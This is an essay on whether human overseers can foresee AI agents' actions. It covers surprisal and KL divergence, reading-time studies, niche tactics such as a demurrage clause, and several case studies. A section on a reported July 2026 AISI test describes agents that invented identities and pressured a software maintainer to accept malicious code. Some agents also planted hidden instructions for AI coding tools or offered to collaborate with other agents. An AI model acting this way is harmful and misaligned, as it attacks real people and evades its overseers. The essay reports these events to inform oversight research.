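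The robotics definition assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal, but she may be wrong about it. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of this field, notes that a plan can be predictable even when the observer has the wrong goal in mind, because the agent may achieve the expected goal while pursuing another. For example, a courier might take the route his employer expects because it passes his brother's house. The employer can predict the route without knowing the reason for it, but that prediction will fail when the brother moves.

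### How well people predict language models

Developers can predict some things about language models very accurately. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) studied systems of the GPT-3 generation, now long outdated. A model's average surprisal on text, called its loss, fell so smoothly with more computation, data and model size that developers could forecast it before training. They could not forecast specific abilities in the same way. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

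Part of that jump may come from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so steady improvement on single digits can look sudden. The broader point doesn't depend on this example. Ganguli and colleagues compare the situation to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Individual outputs were hard to predict even when the request was fixed. When the researchers asked an AI assistant to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems and got the details wrong. A forecast of the loss would not have helped an overseer predict that response.

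*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested a narrower kind of foresight: whether people can predict which questions a model will get right. Online respondents saw a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses across 79 tasks, from law and mathematics to reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to change someone's mind.

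They trained a small language model on these responses and used it to estimate what people would believe after seeing answers from each of eight models. They then scored the beliefs against the models' actual answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 represents a user who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

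People's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best of the eight models when α was 1, with a score of 0.569, but worst when α was 99, with a score of 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. In one of their examples, another large model, Llama-2 70B, correctly tracked one football player's position through a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about a teammate.

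The ranking overstates the differences for cautious users, since even the best of the eight models scored only 0.392. For these users, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. So people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and the weakest models' about 61%. This suggests that people were bad at foreseeing the mistakes of any of these models, and that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its mistakes easier to foresee. The models have since been superseded, and people's expectations have presumably changed too.

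### Supervising agents at work

More recently, Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners about AI agents and then surveyed 115 practitioners on how well they understood what their agents do. In the survey, 73.0% said they understood fully, but 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they reported. These answers are compatible if people feel they understand what they can observe and are unsure about the rest. Several interviewees described their understanding this way. One had approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what they expected.

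Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 63.6% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected. This is sensible, but it makes them less likely to check a harmful request carefully if it looks like what they were expecting.

All these figures are self-reports, and nobody in the study wrote down a prediction and compared it with what an agent did. The researchers also planned a survey question about unexpected behaviour but dropped it after a trial run because the fixed answer options felt too restrictive, which suggests that surprises are hard to list.

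Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people as they each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run their own tests or question the agent before handing in the work.

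They fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect.

In one task, for example, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to suspect that the program might mishandle refunds, which is a modest form of foresight.

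Participants obtained evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. They misread it in five of these, and in another four they understood it but didn't manage to fix the code. In the remaining 34 of the 43 failures, they never obtained the evidence. People in this experiment therefore failed much more often because they didn't look in the right place than because they misunderstood what they found.

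Some of those failures may reflect low effort, since one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. The researchers had also planted the defects, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Still, participants improved after seeing how their first three programs had performed, fixing 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to the defect.

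### Recording foresight in advance

An overseer can be asked after an agent acts whether she would have expected the action. This is easier than asking her to predict it beforehand, but knowing what happened can change her answer, an effect called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments on this bias. People who were told the supposed outcome of an event judged that outcome more likely than they otherwise would have, even when the report was false. They were largely unaware of the effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told and what other people had known.

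*Hindsight bias*, an online essay, describes a typical design from this line of research. Five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Four of the groups had each heard that a different outcome had happened. The fifth had heard nothing about the outcome, so its estimates show what people expect without hindsight.

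The evidence is less settled than the 1975 paper's fame might suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, records three attempts to repeat the work, two of which failed. The successful attempt had 890 participants and repeated the experiment on what people think they would have known, the one closest to an overseer's situation.

There is a reason to record predictions beforehand even if hindsight bias turns out to be small. A question asked afterwards is only about the action that occurred. Almost any single action sounds like something that might have happened, and the overseer never has to weigh it against the alternatives. A better test would go roughly as follows:

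1. Researchers give an overseer the task, the agent's permissions and the background information that she would have at work.
2. Before the agent starts, she lists the kinds of action it might choose and gives each a probability, keeping some for "anything else". She does the same for results. The researchers then lock her list.
3. The agent performs the task 100 times, since the same model can act differently on each run.
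4. Two judges who haven't seen her probabilities decide which entry on the list, if any, covers each action.
5. The overseer sees the actions one at a time, mixed with harmless and harmful ones that the researchers wrote. She says what each would do and whether she would allow it.

Suppose an agent has to correct a wrong invoice. The overseer gives a 60% probability to reissuing the invoice, 25% to editing the customer's record, 10% to emailing the customer and 5% to anything else. On one run, the agent changes the tax rate for every customer. This action wasn't on her list, so she gave it at most 5%, and its surprisal for her is at least 4.3 bits. She may well recognise the problem when she sees the action in step 5, and the test would record that separately.

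Asking for probabilities also discourages an overseer from listing every action she can think of, because spreading probability over many actions would lower her score on the common ones. To measure hindsight bias, the researchers could show a second group of overseers what the agent did and then ask what they would have predicted. The difference between the two groups' predictions would measure the bias for this task.

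The test would probably overstate everyday foresight, because people think harder about what might go wrong when a researcher asks them to write it down. It would also provide little evidence about rare actions, since an action the agent takes once in a thousand runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred.

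## Why text statistics and human expectations differ

Researchers can ask an overseer how likely the agent is to take each kind of action, then run the agent many times to estimate how often it takes each one. They can use both sets of probabilities to calculate how surprised she will be on average, and how much of that surprise she could have avoided by knowing the agent better.

### The two parts of average surprisal

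Let p(x) be the probability that a model takes action x in a given situation, and q(x) the probability that the overseer gave x beforehand. If the model takes x, her surprisal is −log₂ q(x). Her average surprisal weights this figure by how often the model takes each action, and it has two parts:

average surprisal = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

H(p) is the entropy of p, the average surprisal of someone who knew the model's probabilities exactly. A model that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that chooses evenly among eight actions has 3 bits. KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence of p from q, the average extra surprisal from expecting q when the truth is p. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p are identical. The formula follows from writing −log₂ q(x) as −log₂ p(x) + log₂ (p(x) / q(x)) and averaging each term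 over p.

Now take a perfect imitator of the training corpus, which gives every continuation the probability it would have in human writing. Measured by probability, it has no corpus novelty, because its outputs are no more improbable than human text. But KL(p‖q) compares the model with the overseer, and the corpus doesn't appear in it. For a perfect imitator, the term would vanish only if the overseer's expectations matched the corpus too, and for that she would need to know what all its writers tend to do. Training by imitation moves p towards the corpus and leaves q where it was. (The KL penalty that developers use in training concerns a different pair, the trained model and its base model.)

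### A clause from the shipping trade

Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent negotiate freight rates. To get a lower rate, the agent offers the shipowner a demurrage clause, under which the manufacturer pays a daily charge if loading takes longer than agreed. Such clauses are standard among firms that charter ships, but the office manager who oversees the agent has never seen one. The figures that follow are invented.

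The clause appears in 2 of every million documents in the corpus, so a predictor using only this frequency would give it a surprisal of 18.9 bits. But in a negotiation over hiring a ship, the model gives it a probability of 0.4, or 1.3 bits. Like the valve repair described earlier, the clause is rare in the corpus but typical in context. If asked beforehand what the agent might offer, the manager would have given the clause a probability of 0.001, or 10.0 bits.

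To find her average surprisal, treat "clause" and "no clause" as the only two outcomes:

H(p) = 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.97 bits

KL(p‖q) = 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.001) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.999) = 3.46 − 0.44 = 3.02 bits

average surprisal = 0.97 + 3.02 = 3.99 bits

About three-quarters of her surprise comes from not knowing the trade. A shipping broker who gave the clause its true probability of 0.4 would average only 0.97 bits of surprise watching the same agent.

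Making the agent more consistent could make its behavior more surprising to the manager. If further training led it to offer the clause every time, the entropy would fall to zero, but her average surprisal would rise to 10.0 bits. This would presumably not last, since she would learn to expect the clause after seeing it a few times.

KL divergence is also much smaller when people expect something that rarely happens than when they fail to expect something that happens often. If the manager gave the clause a probability of 0.4 and the agent used it only once in a thousand negotiations, the divergence would be 0.73 bits, about a quarter of the original figure. If she had given the clause a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite.

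The result also depends on how finely she divides the agent's options. Suppose she had given "some clause about delays" a probability of 0.3, and the model had given that whole group 0.5. The divergence would then be only 0.13 bits, and grouping outcomes can never increase it. But her prediction would be too broad to be useful, because the group includes both a clause that merely requires the shipowner to report delays and an open-ended daily charge, which she would check far more carefully.

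### Guessing the next word

Most experiments that measure how far human expectations differ from text statistics use single words. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the most likely next token in passages of web text, showing them the real token after each guess. Across 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

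Nobody could get every token right, because a passage can usually continue in several ways. But the best possible predictor would be at least as accurate as GPT-3, so people scored at least 27 percentage points below the highest achievable accuracy. Some of this shortfall has little to do with expectations, because tokens are often fragments of words and the players had not studied how the text was divided. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably.

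Their second experiment estimated people's average surprisal, the quantity in the formula above, with the web text in place of the model's actions. People and models predicted the same text, so the entropy was the same for both and any difference in average surprisal came from the divergence. In each round, a participant saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from the smallest GPT-2 model, and gave the probability that a particular one was real. People's estimated average surprisal was higher than that model's. The estimate is rough, because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to follow. People who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs would also score badly, however good their sense of the language.

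All of these models are obsolete, but the finding about people probably still holds. If a base model imitated web text perfectly, people would find its output as hard to predict as web text itself, and would correctly guess fewer than a third of its tokens.

The players could all write coherent English, which GPT-2 often couldn't. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. The same may be true of overseers. A manager could be able to negotiate a freight rate herself and still be unable to list the ways somebody else might do it.

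### What reading times reveal

People's reading times also reveal their expectations, without requiring them to guess, because they slow down at words they didn't expect. Researchers measure these times by tracking readers' eyes or by having readers press a key to reveal each word. They then test how well a model's surprisals account for the times. If the model's predictions match readers' expectations, its surprisal should be high where readers slow down.

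In early studies, the models that predicted text best also fitted reading times best. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that this relationship reversed from about 2022, when researchers began using larger models with far more training data. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families against the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model fitted best and larger models generally fitted worse.

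Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible and found that the clearest cases were names, followed by other nouns and adjectives. Readers slowed down on these words more than the larger models' surprisals implied. The largest model's average surprisal on them was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, which corresponds to giving the word over four times the probability. The researchers attribute this to knowledge that large models pick up from their training text and that readers don't have.

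One of Oh and Schuler's examples is less convincing, because most readers who see "Elvis" easily predict "Presley", just as a model does. Oh and Schuler also cite earlier research in which names took people longer to process because of the associations they bring to mind. A reader can therefore slow down at a name she fully expected, so some of the misfit on names may be unrelated to prediction.

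Rare words in general show the same pattern. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, sorted the words in four sets of English reading data into five groups by frequency. Small models' advantage in fitting reading times was greatest for the rarest fifth. The researchers also followed the Pythia models through training. The fit to reading times improved over roughly the first 2 billion tokens, as the models learned common words and began on rarer ones. It then got worse over the remaining 298 billion, as the models came to predict rare words better than readers do. The fit got worse faster for the larger models, which learned those words more accurately.

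### Explanations since 2024

These studies used models several generations old. Researchers have since mostly confirmed the pattern but disagreed about its cause. Oh and Linzen propose that models have become superhuman predictors because of two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory of the training text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is likely to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but many readers never learned this or have forgotten it.

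The other is short-term memory of the text in front of the model. A model can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, while people lose track. In studies that Oh and Linzen review, models gave repeated passages a probability close to one, but people predicted the repetition much less accurately. This suggests that an agent could surprise an overseer even if she shared all of its general knowledge. For example, an agent that has just read a 300-page contract may act on a sentence from page 12 that its overseer read last week and has forgotten.

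Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary. For a better test, they suggest timing people as they read about real people and places, and also asking these readers what they already knew. If missing knowledge causes the misfit, the misfit should be smaller for readers who knew the facts.

Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a rival explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They propose that reading times mostly reflect how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. They found that these simple counts, taken from six large text collections, correlated better with reading times than counts of longer sequences did. The surprisals of Pythia models fitted reading times best at about the point in training when those surprisals most resembled the simple counts, and two other families of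 models gave similar results. A plausible physical reason is that a reader's eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before her brain has combined it with everything she has read so far.

If Michaelov and Levy are right, a reader's eyes may slow down at a rare word even when she knows it is coming. Reading times would then be a poor guide to what an overseer expects, since an overseer has much longer than a quarter of a second to think about what an agent might do. Michaelov and Levy also note that stronger models fit some other measures of language processing better than weaker models do. But their account can't explain why people did so badly in the guessing game, which didn't depend on eye movements.

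The misfit seems to extend beyond ordinary prose. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) found, using specially constructed sentences, that larger models were no better at reproducing where readers have difficulty connecting a verb to its subject, and that the largest were worse than smaller models in the same family. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes a 2025 study that extracted predictions from partway through the computation in each of 30 models. These fitted reading times better than the final predictions, but the researchers chose the best stage for each dataset after seeing the results, which inflates the fit.

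Models' predictions and readers' expectations still overlap a great deal. *The Depth of a Prediction* also cites research in which surprisal helped to predict reading times in eleven languages. For both a large model and a reader, "the" is easy to predict and a misplaced verb is unexpected. Their predictions differ most for words that depend on specialist or factual knowledge.

### Readers with different training

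If knowledge affects what readers expect, experts should have different expectations from other people when they read about their own field. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, tested this with eye-tracking data from German students of biology and physics. Models trained to match a reader's background predicted that reader's times better than general models did. According to Oh and Linzen, some training on biology and physics textbooks made a model's predictions more like a specialist's, but too much made the fit worse, probably because the training gave the model more knowledge than the specialist has.

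The students' reading times come from *PoTeC*, a collection of eye-tracking data. In the same data, technical terms slowed readers down, and experts in a text's subject spent less time on it and looked back less often.

In the formula, q is specific to each person. A physicist and a biologist reading the same physics text face the same entropy but different divergences, as the shipping broker and the office manager do. The students' results also give some reason to think that choosing an overseer with the right training could reduce surprise without changing the model.

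### What people judge to be novel

Reading times measure expectation only indirectly. Two studies from 2026 used people's explicit judgments of whether a metaphor is novel. Both relied on crowd workers' ratings of 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. From sets of four metaphors, the workers had picked the most novel and the most conventional. "Arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced" is fairly novel, whereas "attacking" an argument is so conventional that dictionaries list the meaning.

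*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with the surprisal that 16 models gave each word. The highest correlation was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.50 when the model was first given the whole sentence with the metaphorical word left out. Surprisal therefore partly predicts what people find new, but leaves most of the variation in their ratings unexplained. Within each family, the surprisal of larger models matched the ratings less closely, as in the studies of reading times.

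In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) object to reading much into this link. They found that a word's frequency in general English, with a correlation of 0.66, predicted the novelty ratings better than surprisal from any Pythia model they tested. Surprisal from the smallest model came closest, at 0.62, very early in training, when it reflected little more than how common each word was in the training text. Its correlation then fell to 0.45 as the model learned to use context. People tend to rate rare words as novel, and a barely trained model assigns rare words high surprisal, so the two can agree even if the model has nothing like a person's sense of what fits the sentence.

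Frequency can't explain everything. Momen and colleagues also tested 104 words that each appeared in one sentence as a conventional metaphor and in another as a novel one, so frequency was the same for both uses. Surprisal still distinguished the two, and here the larger models did better. A randomly chosen novel metaphor had a higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one 64% of the time with the smallest GPT-2, and 75% of the time with the largest model tested, which was from the Qwen family.

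This result should make us cautious about saying that models simply become less human-like as they grow. Larger models appear to have learned many more rare words and facts than readers have, which makes their surprisals match human reading times less closely. When both sentences use the same word, that advantage matters less, and larger models' better use of context brings them closer to human judgment. The workers had already read each metaphor when they rated it, so their ratings measure something slightly different from foresight.

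### From words to plans

All of these experiments concern words, but overseers mostly need to predict plans. Either can be predictable when the other isn't. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born will fail to predict "Tupelo", but she will expect the name of a city. Oh and Linzen observe that people make broader predictions than models do, based on meaning, so people would also find a plausible but wrong city fairly predictable. Similarly, an overseer may be unable to predict any sentence of an agent's email and still know exactly what the email will ask for. Surprisals add up over a text, so a long email could total hundreds of bits for her, nearly all of them from the choice of words.

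On the other hand, a plan can be surprising even when its wording is predictable. If the freight agent wrote "we agree to pay a daily charge for any delay in loading", the manager could predict each word fairly easily from the ones before it, but she would be surprised that the agent had made the offer.

The word studies therefore support only the limited conclusion that people don't automatically share the expectations of a system that has learned from far more text than they could read. We can't use them to predict how far an overseer's expectations will diverge from an agent's. The knowledge that lets a model predict a rare technical term is probably related to the knowledge that lets it propose an unfamiliar clause, but these experiments don't test the connection.

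Measuring this directly would need a test like the earlier one with the wrong invoice, in which the overseer gave 60%, 25% and 10% to three kinds of action and 5% to anything else. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent took those three kinds of action 50, 20 and 10 times, and changed the tax rate for every customer in the other 20. Using these frequencies as p, the KL divergence would be at least 0.20 bits. That is about a fifteenth of the manager's divergence in the freight example, even though the agent did something potentially disastrous in a fifth of its runs. The formula measures how wrong an overseer's probabilities are but does not account for harm, so researchers would also need to look at which actions she had missed.

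## Tactics common in a specialty but unexpected by overseers

Some actions that an overseer fails to foresee are new to everyone, while others are routine for specialists. Corpus novelty and foreseeability are both matters of degree, but dividing each into high and low gives four combinations. Three of the four cases below involve office agents like those in earlier examples, and the fourth comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

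| | Foreseen by the overseer | Unforeseen by the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical in context** | An agent deletes old log files to free space on a server | A freight agent offers a demurrage clause to an office manager who has never seen one |
| **Novel** | An agent writes a newly worded letter about a late delivery | AlphaGo plays move 37 |

New wording can matter very little. Suppose a furniture shop's agent writes to tell a customer that her wardrobe will arrive on Thursday instead of Tuesday because the lift in her building is broken. Like the contract summary described earlier, the letter has new wording but won't surprise the shop's manager, who asked for it. A filter that stopped outputs with new wording would hold up thousands of letters like this one, but it would let the demurrage clause through if the clause used the trade's standard text.

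### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played on the fifth line, in an empty area of the board. IT Brew (2025) reports that the move seemed like a mistake to the announcers and many of the Go players in the room. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

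This figure came from AlphaGo's model of human play, so it resembles the measure of corpus novelty that uses a base model's probabilities. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. The second stage rewarded winning, so it could favour a move that human players almost never choose. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, says in a caption on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would ever have played the move.

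A low probability isn't remarkable by itself. If a position offers 100 moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human will play one of them about once in every 100 such positions, and most of those moves will be blunders. Move 37 is famous because it was both improbable and good. Lee's move 78, two games later, had the same odds of 1 in 10,000, and it won him the game.

The commentators were not AlphaGo's overseers, but their reaction suggests that hardly anyone watching would have listed the move as a possibility. Many commentators also misjudged it at first. The office manager with the demurrage clause could have phoned a shipping broker, but DeepMind's staff could not have solved their problem by consulting a better player, because AlphaGo's opponent was already one of the best in the world.

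### How a niche tactic gets past an overseer

A niche tactic is a method that is standard in one specialty but little known outside it, such as the demurrage clause.

A search for tactics that are absent from the training data won't flag a niche tactic, because the data contains it. The agent's own uncertainty won't flag it either, because the agent may be confident that the tactic is standard. The agent also may not explain the tactic, because specialists mostly write for one another and leave out what every colleague knows, and a model that imitates their writing will tend to do the same.

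For example, solicitors in England often write "without prejudice" at the top of a letter that offers to settle a dispute. The phrase generally stops the other side from using the letter as evidence in court, and solicitors don't explain this to each other. If the furniture shop's agent put the phrase on a letter offering an angry customer a partial refund, the manager might take it for a courtesy and miss its legal effect, even though she had foreseen the offer and understood the rest of the letter.

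An overseer who knows her own job well can still often encounter unexpected tactics that are common in other specialties, because a general-purpose agent uses methods from far more fields than she has worked in. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent uses a tactic from a specialty she doesn't know on 2% of tasks. Over 100 tasks, the chance that it does so at least once is 87%. The rate would be lower for an agent that did only one familiar kind of work.

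In one respect a niche tactic is easier to deal with than a new one, because people who use it already know what can go wrong. A charterer knows what daily rate is reasonable and which delays the clause should exclude.

### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a more serious case in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer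 refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

By these figures, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, included at least one such action. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the rules, though agents in other runs broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

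AISI called the agents' behaviour "new" and wrote that their activity showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". "Novel" could mean that nobody had used these methods before, that no AI system had, or that AISI had not seen an AI system use them. AISI's other statements fit the last meaning best. It said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and that it had never before observed an agent attempting social engineering, the manipulation of people to get around security, against real targets. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* also stressed the lack of prompting. None of these statements claims that the methods were new to the world, and AISI described most of them with names that security specialists have used for years.

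Most of the actions had human precedents. People were inventing identities, sending malicious files and hiding evidence long before AI agents existed. The attempt on the software project resembles a case from 2024, when an engineer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor known as Jia Tan had added the code after years of apparently helpful work, and other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the maintainer to share control of the project.

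Some of the agents also planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. This method is only a few years old, like the tools themselves, but people used it before agents did. Another agent publicly offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. This tactic has the weakest human precedent, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's agents had shared material with one another over several weeks.

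So the actions, like the demurrage clause, were probably typical but unforeseen. This is a judgment, because nobody has published the probability that a base model would assign to these actions in that setting. The web contains many accounts of break-ins that relied on deceiving people, but also many of authorised security tests in which the testers stayed within agreed limits, and an agent that imitated those testers would have stayed within the limits too. Later reinforcement learning may have influenced the actions more than either kind of account.

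Observers disagreed about whether anyone should have been surprised. AISI said it had not anticipated that agents would use their internet access to act against real people. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given how AISI had set up the test. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the behaviour has roots in the old problem of systems finding unexpected shortcuts to the goal they were given. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Willison and Mitchell commented after the event, so hindsight bias may have made the outcome look more obvious than it was.

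AISI had foreseen that internet access could cause trouble in general, but it had not prepared for the specific kind that occurred. With earlier models, it had judged that the benefits of internet access justified the risk, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

People stopped the worst attempt because they recognised it. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI credits standard good practice and human judgment, but warns that the margin was narrow in several cases. Those practices exist because people had tried similar tricks before. If the methods had been new to everyone, fewer people would have known what to look for. Anyone who reads "novel" as "without precedent" might design new defences when it is more urgent to apply the existing ones.

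### Surprise mistaken for novelty

When people have never seen something before, they easily conclude that nobody has. OpenAI staff made this mistake publicly in October 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that lists them and marks which are open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades.

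Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own, but Bloom's account suggests that the model supplied references and a person then described them as discoveries.

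The label on the website recorded what one expert knew, but readers took it as a statement about all of mathematics. Probably few people know the Erdős problems better than Bloom, yet he had missed solutions in the literature. Even a specialist's surprise is therefore weak evidence that something is new.

Charterers use the demurrage clause all the time, but a solution that appears in a single forgotten paper may be one that hardly any mathematician would produce. An output can therefore be atypical without being novel. The paper may not be in the training corpus either, since a model that can search the web can find texts it wasn't trained on.

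AI systems may still be able to produce new mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that when OpenAI announced another result in May 2026, it published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom. In 2026, Epoch AI counted 652 unsolved problems among the 1,217 on Bloom's site, so many remain to try.

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme claim is harder to settle. On 23 September 2026, the company announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes,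 one for a known enzyme and one for an unidentified protein. The arrangement looks like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern alongside it. The claimed novelty is therefore the combination of the enzyme and the pattern, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

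Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. In an email to CNN, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called it "essentially the same finding". His team had not published the finding, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts and unpublished results with Claude while using it for his research and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

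Some biologists already knew of the system, if Mestre is right that the systems are the same. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who had discussed the work with him for years, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic's statement about published work could still be true, because specialists often know things long before they publish them.

It is also unclear whether Claude found the pattern independently. NDTV says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's material. Mestre finds the overlap striking, particularly because Claude turned to the same 2022 experiment his team had analysed, but he accepts that coincidences happen. Outsiders can't check because they can't search the training data or a full record of what the agents did.

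If Anthropic is right, the pattern may well have been missing from the training corpus, even though a few biologists would have listed it as a possible result of such a search. For those biologists the output was novel but foreseeable, like the letter about the wardrobe, though almost no one else would have foreseen it. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude was partly repeating something it had learned. Readers of the announcement would have been equally surprised either way.

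### The objection that some specialist always knew

Charterers knew about the clause, security experts about the tricks, and apparently a few biologists about the enzymes. One could object that a typical tactic is never really unforeseen, because some specialist always knew about it. On this view, the problem is staffing, and an organisation with the right people would not be surprised.

Whether an output is foreseeable depends on who is overseeing it. A charterer in Rotterdam who knows a tactic can't turn down a clause that an office manager in Leeds is about to approve. Organisations can do something about niche tactics because, by definition, somebody already knows them.

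Patent law separates the two issues. To decide whether an invention is new, examiners compare it with the prior art, which is roughly everything that was public before the applicant filed. One obscure document that describes the whole invention is enough to defeat the application, even if nobody remembers it. Examiners then ask whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, an imaginary person who is presumed to know all the relevant prior art. In *In re Winslow* (1966), an American court pictured him working in his shop with the documents hanging on the walls around him.

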